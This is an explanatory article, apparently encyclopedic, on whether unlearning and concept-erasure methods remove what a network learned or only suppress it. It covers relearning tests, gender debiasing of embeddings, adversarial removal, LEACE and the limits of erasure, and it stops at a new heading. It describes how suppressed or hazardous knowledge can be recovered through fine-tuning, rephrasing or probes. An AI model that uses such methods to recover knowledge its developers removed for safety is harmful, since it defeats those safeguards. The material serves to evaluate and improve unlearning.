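# Suppression versus removal: when AI safety methods hide what a model has learned instead of deleting it

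## What it means to hide or to remove something a network has learned

A neural network learns many things during training that its developers may later want to remove, such as an association between gender and occupation, somebody's phone number, a page of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help in making a weapon. Training a new network without this material usually costs too much, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that alter the finished network or the software around it. Many of these methods stop the material from appearing in the network's answers, but later experiments have often recovered it with little effort, which means that the network still contained it.

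Suppose two language models both answer "1949" when asked whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. A researcher then briefly trains both models on the years of other events, none of which gives a clue to the WHO's. Afterwards, model A answers 1948 and also gets most of the other dates left out of the training right, while model B still does no better than chance. The extra training could not have taught model A those dates, so it must have had them already. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a full experiment with this design and uses the WHO question as an example.

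The comparison needs many dates because a single right answer may be luck. Chance accuracy is the share of questions that blind guessing would get right, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A model that has lost a set of facts should score close to chance. A score far below chance would also be a warning, since consistently avoiding the right option requires information about which one it is.

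Model A's knowledge was *suppressed*: the model stopped showing it, but anyone able to train the model can restore the knowledge with less training than teaching it from scratch would take. After *removal*, a stronger condition, a model is no more useful for recovering the knowledge than one that never had it. Model B behaves like a model that never had the knowledge.

Suppression is enough for some purposes. Someone who can only type questions into a company's chatbot may never get past it, and Deeb and Roger grant that making dangerous information hard to reach may be enough for safety. They still aim for removal because it is difficult to measure how hard information is to reach, and researchers have tended to overestimate it. The case for removal is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. According to the *International AI Safety Report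 2026*, safeguards on these models are easier to strip away, and developers cannot recall the models. The difference may also matter legally. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that a method that only suppresses outputs would probably not satisfy a law that requires training data to be deleted.

Fairness researchers ran into the problem from 2016 on, when they tried to remove gender from word representations. Privacy researchers had the same problem when they tried to remove memorised text, as did AI safety researchers with hazardous knowledge. It was still unsolved in September 2026, when Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri asked in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026) whether a deliberately tiny network had lost a feature or only stopped showing it in its output.

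### Weights, representations and probes

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its *weight*. During *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the network's output. This takes weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples and costs far less. The safety training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests is one kind of fine-tuning.

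After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The *representation*, the list of numbers that a layer computes from the input and passes on, changes from one question to the next. The last step turns the final representation into a score for every word that could come next. The WHO's founding year can therefore be present in two ways. It is in the representation only if the network has computed it for this particular question. Even if the network hasn't, the year can still be in the weights, and a different question or further training could bring it out. Nobody can simply look it up in the weights because, as Bogen and colleagues stress, a model is not a database with an entry that one could find and delete.

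Representations are easier to search. A *probe* is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's representations, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, without changing the model. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. A *nonlinear* probe, usually a small neural network, can also use how the numbers relate to one another. If a model marked a property by giving two numbers the same sign, and its absence by giving them opposite signs, no weighted sum would separate the two cases, but a small network easily could.

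That flexibility makes nonlinear probes harder to trust. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which researchers train the same probe on random labels, which it can get right only by memorising. They then subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tends to be small for nonlinear probes, so a high score may come from memorisation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises the more general worry that a probe flexible enough to fit anything can succeed whether or not the representation holds the property in any useful sense.

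*Unlearning* is the usual name for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. It typically uses a *forget set* of examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set* of examples on which it should perform as well as before. Without the retain set, a method could pass by ruining the model's other abilities. In privacy work, the forget set is part of the training data, such as one person's records. In safety work, it is a curated sample that represents an unwanted capability and need not come from the training data, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains.

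Someone then has to decide exactly what the unwanted material includes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of data, and use terms such as suppression, editing or alignment for the other goals. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" more loosely.

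### Where a behaviour can stop

A method can stop an unwanted answer in a filter outside the model, at the last step, in the representations, or in the weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, similarly sorts suppression methods by the part of the model each one acts on.

A filter leaves the network's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the filter has the original. An input filter blocks a question before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the finished answer and withholds it if it contains something forbidden. Bogen and colleagues point out that an output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him. The system would therefore still contain information about him in its filter, even if its image model no longer contained any.

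The last step of a network turns the final representation into a score for each possible answer. A method can lower the unwanted answer's score at this step and leave the knowledge intact in the representation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes this point mathematically. Making the last step insensitive to a piece of knowledge can bring the amount visible in the output close to zero, but the amount in the hidden representations depends only on the earlier layers. Sometimes a small change is enough to hide the knowledge. In the small networks of Samanta and colleagues, training had pushed one output below the threshold at which it responds, and restoring a single number to its old value partly brought detection back. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which analyzed twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers, also traced most of the apparent forgetting to this last step.

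Other methods act on the representations. Concept erasure edits them so that a probe can no longer predict a property such as gender from them. Some unlearning methods train a few layers to turn any text on a forbidden topic into a scrambled representation, so that later layers receive little usable information. Both approaches leave in place the weights upstream of the edit that computed the property, and sometimes a trace of the property in a form that the edit did not target. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes such weakening as a separate level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting. Yoon and colleagues add that scrambling makes a model confused about the topic, so it behaves differently from a model that never trained on it.

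To remove knowledge, a method must change the information stored in the weights. Fine-tuning can be mistaken for removal because it changes weights even when its only effect is to lower a score at the last step. The most direct attempt at removal is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, pushing the weights away from values that make the unwanted text likely. Ren and colleagues class it among the methods intended to remove knowledge, but report that no theory guarantees removal and that growing evidence points to suppression.

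Even if removal succeeds completely, the model may still be able to work out what was removed from the rest of its knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that has lost one phone number still has the general pattern of phone numbers and may produce that one. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect the same of dangerous capabilities, which a model may reassemble from harmless knowledge that it should keep.

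### How researchers look for what remains

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical answers using quite different computations. Repeating the original test questions therefore cannot establish what an altered model still contains. Researchers have four main ways to investigate further. In each, a positive result shows a way to reach the knowledge, but a negative result applies only to the ways that researchers tried.

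Probing is the most direct test. If a simple probe, with proper controls, predicts the property from the altered model's representations, then the representations still carry it, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the property may be encoded in a form too complicated for that probe, or it may be stored in the weights without appearing in the representations. Deeb and Roger mention models on which probes scored poorly but other tests still recovered the knowledge.

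Researchers can also switch off an internal component, or delete one direction from the representation, and see how the output changes. If a missing answer returns, the network still had the knowledge and the component was suppressing it. If an ability fails, the component was contributing to it. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because networks often store the same information in several places and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues warn, another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

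Rephrasing the question requires no access to the model's internals. If the model answers correctly when the question is paraphrased or translated, an ordinary user can reach the knowledge, provided that the new wording does not itself supply it. A wrong answer shows less because nobody can try every wording. Deeb and Roger cite an unlearning method that withstood many automated attempts but failed against ones written by people.

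Further training, the approach in the WHO example, changes the model's weights. If accuracy returns on facts that were left out of this training and can't be guessed from the ones included, the model must still have held them. If accuracy doesn't return, the knowledge may still be there, hidden in a way the training failed to undo. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss knowledge if a model hides each fact in a different part of the network.

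Positive results can also mislead. When Samanta and colleagues tried a second repair on their silent output, the output rose, but more for inputs that lacked the feature than for inputs that had it. They count a recovery only when the restored output distinguishes inputs with the feature from those without it.

### The never-exposed model

Suppose an altered model regains its lost facts after a hundred steps of further training. That is fast only if a model never trained on those facts would need many more steps to learn them. Deeb and Roger identify the lack of this comparison as the main weakness of tests that only measure relearning time. The natural baseline is a *never-exposed model*, which developers train in the same way but without the material in question. Researchers also call it an oracle or a retrained model.

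Comparing a model with one that never saw the data can reverse the conclusion drawn from a simple score. A never-exposed model often gives partly correct or reasonable answers on the missing topic because it can draw on general knowledge. A model that refuses every question on the topic scores zero, so by score alone it appears to have forgotten more. But Yoon and colleagues observe that the refusing model is further from a model that never saw the data. Matching a never-exposed model's answers is not enough to show removal either. Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate a never-exposed model almost perfectly, and it still relearned the missing material faster than the never-exposed model did.

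The standard can also be used to check the tests. To make sure that training on some facts does not teach others, Deeb and Roger invented a list of people with random birth years and trained a model on part of the list, none of which it had seen before. Its accuracy on the remaining people was at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

Retraining from scratch is often called the "gold standard", and Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep the quotation marks. Someone must first decide what data to leave out, and the model may still learn the same content from the data that remains. They describe an image model whose developers had excluded copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but which could still produce pictures of him on request because it had seen him in people's personal photographs. Training is also partly random, so two never-exposed models will differ, and an unlearned model should be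 compared with the range of models that such training could produce. Retraining is also expensive. Lee and colleagues could afford to train a never-exposed version for their language experiment because the model had only 100 million parameters. For a large commercial model, this would mean paying for pretraining again, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

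## Gender and race in word and sentence representations, 2016 to 2019

From 2016 on, fairness researchers tried to remove gender associations from *word embeddings*, which were then a standard component of language software. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called its vector. An algorithm learns the vectors from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, whereas a modern language model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text.

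### The gender direction

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding of Google News text that represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. In this embedding, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

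Such analogies are weak evidence, though they made the problem famous. The usual procedure excludes any answer that repeats a word from the question, so it can never return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that the way researchers used analogies exaggerated some of them and perhaps hid others.

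A more direct measure uses the *gender direction*, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Multiplying a word's vector by this direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives the word's *projection*, which is positive if the word leans towards "he" and negative if it leans towards "she". Single pairs are noisy ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs and found one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. Even with the single pair "she" and "he", the projections of occupations agree fairly well with US crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the occupations are, with a correlation of 0.51.

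### Two methods that target the direction

The main method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, *hard debiasing*, edits a finished embedding. It needs a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "queen". The researchers took 218 of these from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. All other words count as neutral. For each neutral word w, the *neutralise* step subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction g, then scales the result back to length 1:

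new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The *equalise* step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so they differ only along g. Afterwards, "babysit" is equally close to both.

The edit itself sets the projection of neutral words to zero. Crowd workers also judged 6% of the edited embedding's top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19% before the edit, and scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. But the program found those analogies by searching for word pairs that differ along the "she"–"he" direction, so the analogy test also depended on the direction the edit targeted.

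Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, built the separation into training instead. They started from GloVe, a common algorithm that fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together. Their gender-neutral version, GN-GloVe, minimises a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary error. J_D falls as the last number of the vector differs more between male words such as "waiter" and female words such as "waitress", so training concentrates gender in that number. J_E grows when the remaining numbers of a neutral word's vector project onto the gender direction, which the program re-estimates on every pass through the data. The two λ values set the weights of J_D and J_E. Anyone who wants a gender-neutral vector can then drop the last number.

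Zhao and colleagues also measured the average projection of occupation words, which was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. A low score confirms that a method did what it was designed to do, but it cannot show whether gender is still recoverable in some other way.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this gap. They used "indirect bias" to mean gender-based associations between neutral words, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football". Hard debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations nearest to "softball", though "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five. They had no ground truth for such associations, so they could not say how much indirect bias remained overall.

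### Recovering gender from the edited vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender information that remained in the embeddings both teams had published. They set aside words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their projection onto the gender direction before debiasing. They then checked whether they could still recover the labels from the debiased vectors.

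In one test, a clustering algorithm sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups using only the similarity of their vectors. If the vectors retained no trace of gender, the groups would match the labels about half the time. In another test, the researchers trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 labelled words and scored it on 4,000 it had not seen. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias.

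| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier, accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The final tests used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets. After either method, male and female first names still differed significantly in how close they were to career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words.

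The arithmetic of the edit explains why so much survived. The similarity of two vectors u and v of length 1 is the sum of their products over all 300 dimensions, and one can split it into two parts:

u · v = (u · g)(v · g) + the similarity in the other 299 dimensions

Neutralising removes only the product (u · g)(v · g) from the similarity between two words. In the Google News embedding, occupations had an average component of 0.08 along g, ignoring sign. For two such occupations, the product is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. "Nurse" therefore moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program can still infer its old association from those neighbours. Some pairs change more, as "receptionist" and "softball" did, but Gonen and Goldberg note that most keep their previous similarity almost by definition.

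They worried less about analogies than about software that sorts job applications. Even with the edited embeddings, a classifier that never sees an applicant's gender could learn from past decisions to prefer some stereotypically male words, then extend that preference to other stereotypically male words.

### What the edits achieved

Both methods removed bias as their creators defined it. Gonen and Goldberg themselves call hard debiasing a "perfect solution" to the narrower problem of removing the gender direction from neutral words. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that subtracting the projection can be equivalent to training on unbiased text. They call text unbiased when the two words in a chosen pair, such as "man" and "woman", are interchangeable in the word counts for every other word.

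This comes close to the standard of a never-exposed model, but the theorem holds only if the embedding reproduces the word counts without error, the vectors keep their original lengths, and the edit removes every direction that the chosen pairs span. Bolukbasi and colleagues had scaled all vectors to length 1 and removed only the main direction. Even when the conditions hold, the proof covers only the listed pairs. An embedding that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still favour "policeman" over "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why the clusters survived.

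Gender is a legitimate part of what many words mean. *OSCaR* (2020) criticises projection methods both for leaving bias behind and for weakening the valid link between "pregnant" and "mother". Legitimate gender associations also complicate the recovery tests. The most female-biased words that Gonen and Goldberg clustered included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male list included "teammates" and "training camp". An embedding trained on text without stereotypes would probably still group sports words together, apart from words about motherhood. Gonen and Goldberg had no such embedding and compared each edited embedding with a biased one, so their 92.5% result shows that the old labels could be recovered, but not how much of the remaining information was stereotype.

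### Training against an adversary

A list of word pairs is one way to specify gender. *Adversarial training* avoids the need for one by letting a second network find whatever gives the attribute away. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested it on whole tweets. An encoder h turned each tweet x into a representation h(x). A classifier c used this to predict y, which was either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary, another small network, used the same representation to predict z, the author's race, gender or age group. Training pursued two goals at once:

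- the adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), z), its own error;
- the encoder and classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z), so they gain when the main task succeeds and when the adversary fails.

The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which looked like complete removal. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, the *attacker*, on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets.

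| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training did remove some of the information. The attacker's accuracy fell from 14.5 points above chance to 6 for race in the sentiment task, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender.

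Each update to the encoder only has to defeat one adversary with its current weights, not every possible classifier, so moving the information into a form those weights miss is enough. While the adversary learns to read the new form, the encoder changes again, so the adversary can stay near 50% even though the information is still there. Once training ends, the encoder stops changing, and a new classifier can be trained to read whatever form the information ended up in. Elazar and Goldberg count an attribute as "guarded" only if nobody can train a classifier that beats chance on it, and defeating one adversary does not establish that. Some later erasure methods rely on a proof instead of an adversary.

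Stronger adversaries helped only partly. The researchers enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave its error more weight, and trained several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race and sentiment to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Rare words may explain part of the leak, because training adjusts their vectors only a few times. Tweets that the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which they were guessing.

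These leaks may not extend far beyond the original data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments. The attacker scored between 53% and 54% on tweets by people who were not in the training data, and its score mostly fell to about chance on other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews. The same was largely true of an encoder without adversarial training, so there may have been little general information about gender or age to remove.

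Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the evidence is better. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg's attacker reached 59.7% accuracy, higher than on the original test tweets. However, the race labels were estimated from an author's location and choice of words, so the attacker may have been detecting dialect. Barrett and colleagues accept the 2018 paper's main conclusion that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

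There is some evidence that adversarial training removes gender bias from word embeddings better than projection does. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on an embedding of one short book. Clusters matched gender for 99.4% of words before any edit, 88.9% after projection and 66% after adversarial training. The vocabulary had only 1,312 words, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold in an embedding of normal size.

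### Whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in applications

People encounter word embeddings only through the software that uses them, and Zhao and colleagues found that editing the vectors made one such application fairer. They trained systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then compared scores on sentences that fit a stereotype ("he" is the CEO) with scores on sentences that reverse it ("she" is the CEO). With ordinary GloVe, the system scored 30.2 points higher on the stereotyped sentences. The gap fell to 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 when they also dropped its gender coordinate, and 15.7 with hard debiasing. Suppressing the gender direction roughly halved the bias in this application, even though gender was still recoverable from the vectors.

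Hard debiasing widened the accuracy gap between women and men in a system that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) compared the shares of women and men in each occupation whom the system classified correctly. Averaged over 28 occupations, the difference grew from 0.091 to 0.119 after debiasing. The accuracy of a probe trained to predict gender from the system's final representation also rose slightly, from 86% to 88%.

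Their explanation is that hard debiasing leaves words like "he" and "she" gendered on purpose. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and removing the noise from their small, erratic gender components made the clear signal from the pronouns easier to detect. When Prost and colleagues applied the edit to every word, including pronouns, the gap fell to 0.069 and the probe's accuracy to 66%, with almost no loss in accuracy on occupations. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) describes another mixed case, in which a detector of abusive language was fairest when its developers combined debiased embeddings with gender-swapped training examples.

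Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems that use them. They raised and lowered the bias of English and Spanish embeddings, trained hundreds of systems on them, and compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the systems' errors in resolving pronouns and detecting hate speech. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. They left out hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the applications, but the experiments of Zhao and Prost suggest that it does change the applications, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

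Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. For example, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had compared a WEAT score for mathematics and the arts with errors about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) took the words for each WEAT score from the application's test data. The correlation with bias in resolving pronouns then rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, but the correlation with bias in hate-speech detection stayed weak or absent. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports the same sensitivity in language models, where a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset from the one they used for the application.

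A score on the embedding can therefore be informative about one application and useless for another. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also warns that such a score can change without any change in behaviour. Even in the pronoun task, where the correlation was strongest, Katô and Miyao found that systems using an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still did about ten points better on stereotyped sentences.

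## Linear concept erasure and what its guarantee leaves out

Hard debiasing removed a single gender direction, and Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training worked only against the adversary used in training. Later researchers wanted a concept erasure method that they could prove worked and that changed the rest of the representation as little as possible. Much of this work used BERT, a Google language model that represents each text, or each word in its context, as a list of 768 numbers.

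### Removing one direction after another

In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and four colleagues published *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It first trains a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the program subtracts the part of every representation that lies along it, as hard debiasing did with the gender direction. The edited representations lie in the classifier's *nullspace*, so that classifier can no longer detect the property. A new classifier trained on them usually still beats chance, so the program removes its direction too, and repeats the process until new classifiers no longer beat chance.

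One round is rarely enough because training accounts for how the numbers vary together, which usually tilts the classifier's direction away from the line between the two class averages. Removing the tilted direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, which the next classifier can use.

INLP's repeated edits do a lot of damage. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions over 20 rounds with 18 categories, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. When BERT's predictions got worse, it was hard to tell whether the cause was the loss of part-of-speech information or the loss of nearly half the representation. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), deleted only 17 dimensions.

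### Guardedness and the equal-means theorem

LEACE uses an exact definition of success. A representation *guards* a property against a family of classifiers if none of them predicts the property better than the best constant guess, which is the same for every input. For example, if the property is the author's gender and women wrote 60% of the texts, the best constant guess is a 60% probability of "woman" for every text.

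*Linear* guardedness covers classifiers that compute their scores as b + Mx, where x is the representation, M holds the weights and b is a constant. "Better" means a lower *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes. The definition covers every convex loss, including the commonly used ones. A loss is convex if the average loss of several predictions is always at least the loss of their average prediction (Jensen's inequality).

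Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation linearly guards a property if and only if every class has the same mean representation. To see why equal means are enough, take any linear classifier and any class z:

average loss on class z ≥ loss of the average score on class z = loss of the score b + M(mean of class z)

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because averaging a linear classifier's scores gives the same result as scoring the average input. If all classes share the same mean, the final score is the same for every class, so it is a constant guess. Therefore, no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

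Conversely, suppose a constant guess achieves the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights M must then be zero. This slope is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible edit:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all representations. The matrix W *whitens* the data, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, with no correlations. P then *projects* the whitened data onto the directions in which the class means differ, and W⁺ *unwhitens* the projection by restoring the original scale. The formula subtracts the result from x.

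Whitening keeps the edit small. With two classes, the formula moves each representation along the line between the two class means, by an amount that depends on the best linear estimate of its class. If a text's representation gives no linear evidence about gender, the formula leaves it unchanged. An ordinary projection, like the one in hard debiasing, would move that representation if it had any component along the line, even one unrelated to gender. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit of the form Px + b achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change.

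The LEACE paper also reports a test on BERT representations of short biographies, labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. After LEACE was applied, new linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in the share of people classified correctly shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier to the edited representations brought it back up to 0.158. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, because the method equalises the average representations of all women and all men, while the averages within one profession may still differ.

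### What equal means leave in place

In a simple example, each representation consists of two numbers. Class A contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the representation linearly guards the class. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with zero weights and gives every point a 50% chance of belonging to A. LEACE returns all four points unchanged because there is no difference in means to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so any classifier that can compute the product can separate the classes perfectly.

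Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers the loss, not accuracy. A line drawn by hand to separate (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly. The theorem still holds because a score that rises towards (1, 1) must fall towards (−1, −1), which is also in A, and the extra loss there at least cancels the gain.

In their subtitle, Belrose and colleagues claim only "perfect linear concept erasure". If no linear classifier can find gender in a representation, it doesn't follow that gender is gone. Where the representation also holds gender in a nonlinear form, a suitable classifier can still find it after LEACE is applied. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear classifier is infeasible without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a representation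 could contain the property in encrypted form.

### Whether networks use what linear erasure leaves

Linear erasure may still be enough if networks depend on linear information. Interpretability researchers have found that networks encode many features as directions in their representations, and each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. If a network gets information about gender from such a direction, removing the direction removes the information it uses. Any remaining nonlinear information that only a purpose-built probe can detect might never affect the output. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary for erasing concepts from deep networks.

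To test how much language models rely on linear information, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove linear information about parts of speech from every layer of seven models. They fitted each layer's edit after editing the earlier layers, since each edit changes the input to later ones. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model clearly relied on linearly encoded grammar, though it is less certain how much. An earlier linear method raised the error to 3.24 bits, worse than the 2.90 achieved by a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Belrose and colleagues attributed the larger increase to damage to other features.

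The experiment shows that these models use linear information, but it does not rule out that they could use other information too. A layer applies a nonlinear function after its weighted sums, so a network can compute products like the one in the four-point example. A second classifier can predict the erased property even from the output probabilities of a linear classifier with several classes.

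Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested whether networks can learn without linear information. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after using LEACE to give all ten classes the same average image. They measured how hard the classes were to learn by *description length*, which adds up a network's errors on held-out images as its training set grows.

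| Network | Original images | After LEACE | After quadratic erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2, a transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE slowed learning in all four networks but didn't prevent it, and it barely slowed ConvNeXt. The two experiments are compatible because a finished network that relies on certain directions for grammar can't adapt when they disappear, while a network trained on the edited data can learn to use whatever remains. Linear erasure therefore protects better against a fixed system than against someone who can train a new one.

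### Matching more than the means

The last column of the table shows an attempt to close the gap in the four-point example. Quirke and Belrose extended the theorem to polynomial classifiers, which may multiply up to N coordinates. These classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every such product has the same average in each class. In the example, the product of the two coordinates averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a quadratic classifier can tell the classes apart.

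The QLEACE method gives all classes the same mean and the same covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It applies a different transformation to each class, so the user must already know an example's class to erase it. LEACE needs the labels only to fit the edit.

Transforming each class separately can also add information about the class. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the original images all lie inside a box. Each class's transformation turns the box into a slightly different slanted shape, and a powerful enough network can learn to tell the shapes apart. ConvNeXt's description length fell from 5.09 to 1.67, so erasure had made the classes much easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. In the two modern networks, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data and then dropped sharply, so a shorter experiment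 would have made the erasure look successful.

A variant that applies the same transformation to every class cannot backfire in this way, but it leaves some quadratic information behind. It also made the images slightly easier for ConvNeXt to learn than the originals, with a description length of 4.92. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE a more reliable way to make a feature harder to learn.

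### The limits of perfect erasure

Whatever the degree of the polynomial, a more complex classifier might still recover the property. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) instead starts from the condition that no classifier of any kind can beat a constant guess. In information theory, this means that the *mutual information* I(Z; A) between the edited representation Z and the property A is zero. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

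Zero is easy to reach by replacing every representation with random numbers, which also destroys everything useful. The harder problem is to keep as much information as possible about the original representation X. The paper gives an upper limit:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows the property. Every bit kept beyond this limit reveals at least one bit about the property.

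The four points show how an edit can reach the limit. If they are equally likely, a point carries two bits of information, one of which is its class. Deleting the second number erases the class perfectly, because the remaining number is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes, but it keeps the other bit. Anyone who later learns the class can restore the deleted number, which equals the first in class A and is its opposite in class B. In general, an edit that perfectly erases a property reaches the limit exactly when the edited representation and the property together determine the original.

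The proof assumes that the number of possible representations is finite and larger than the number of classes, and that no representation occurs in more than one class. Even then, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that for some data there may be no edit that reaches the limit.

### Nonlinear erasure in practice

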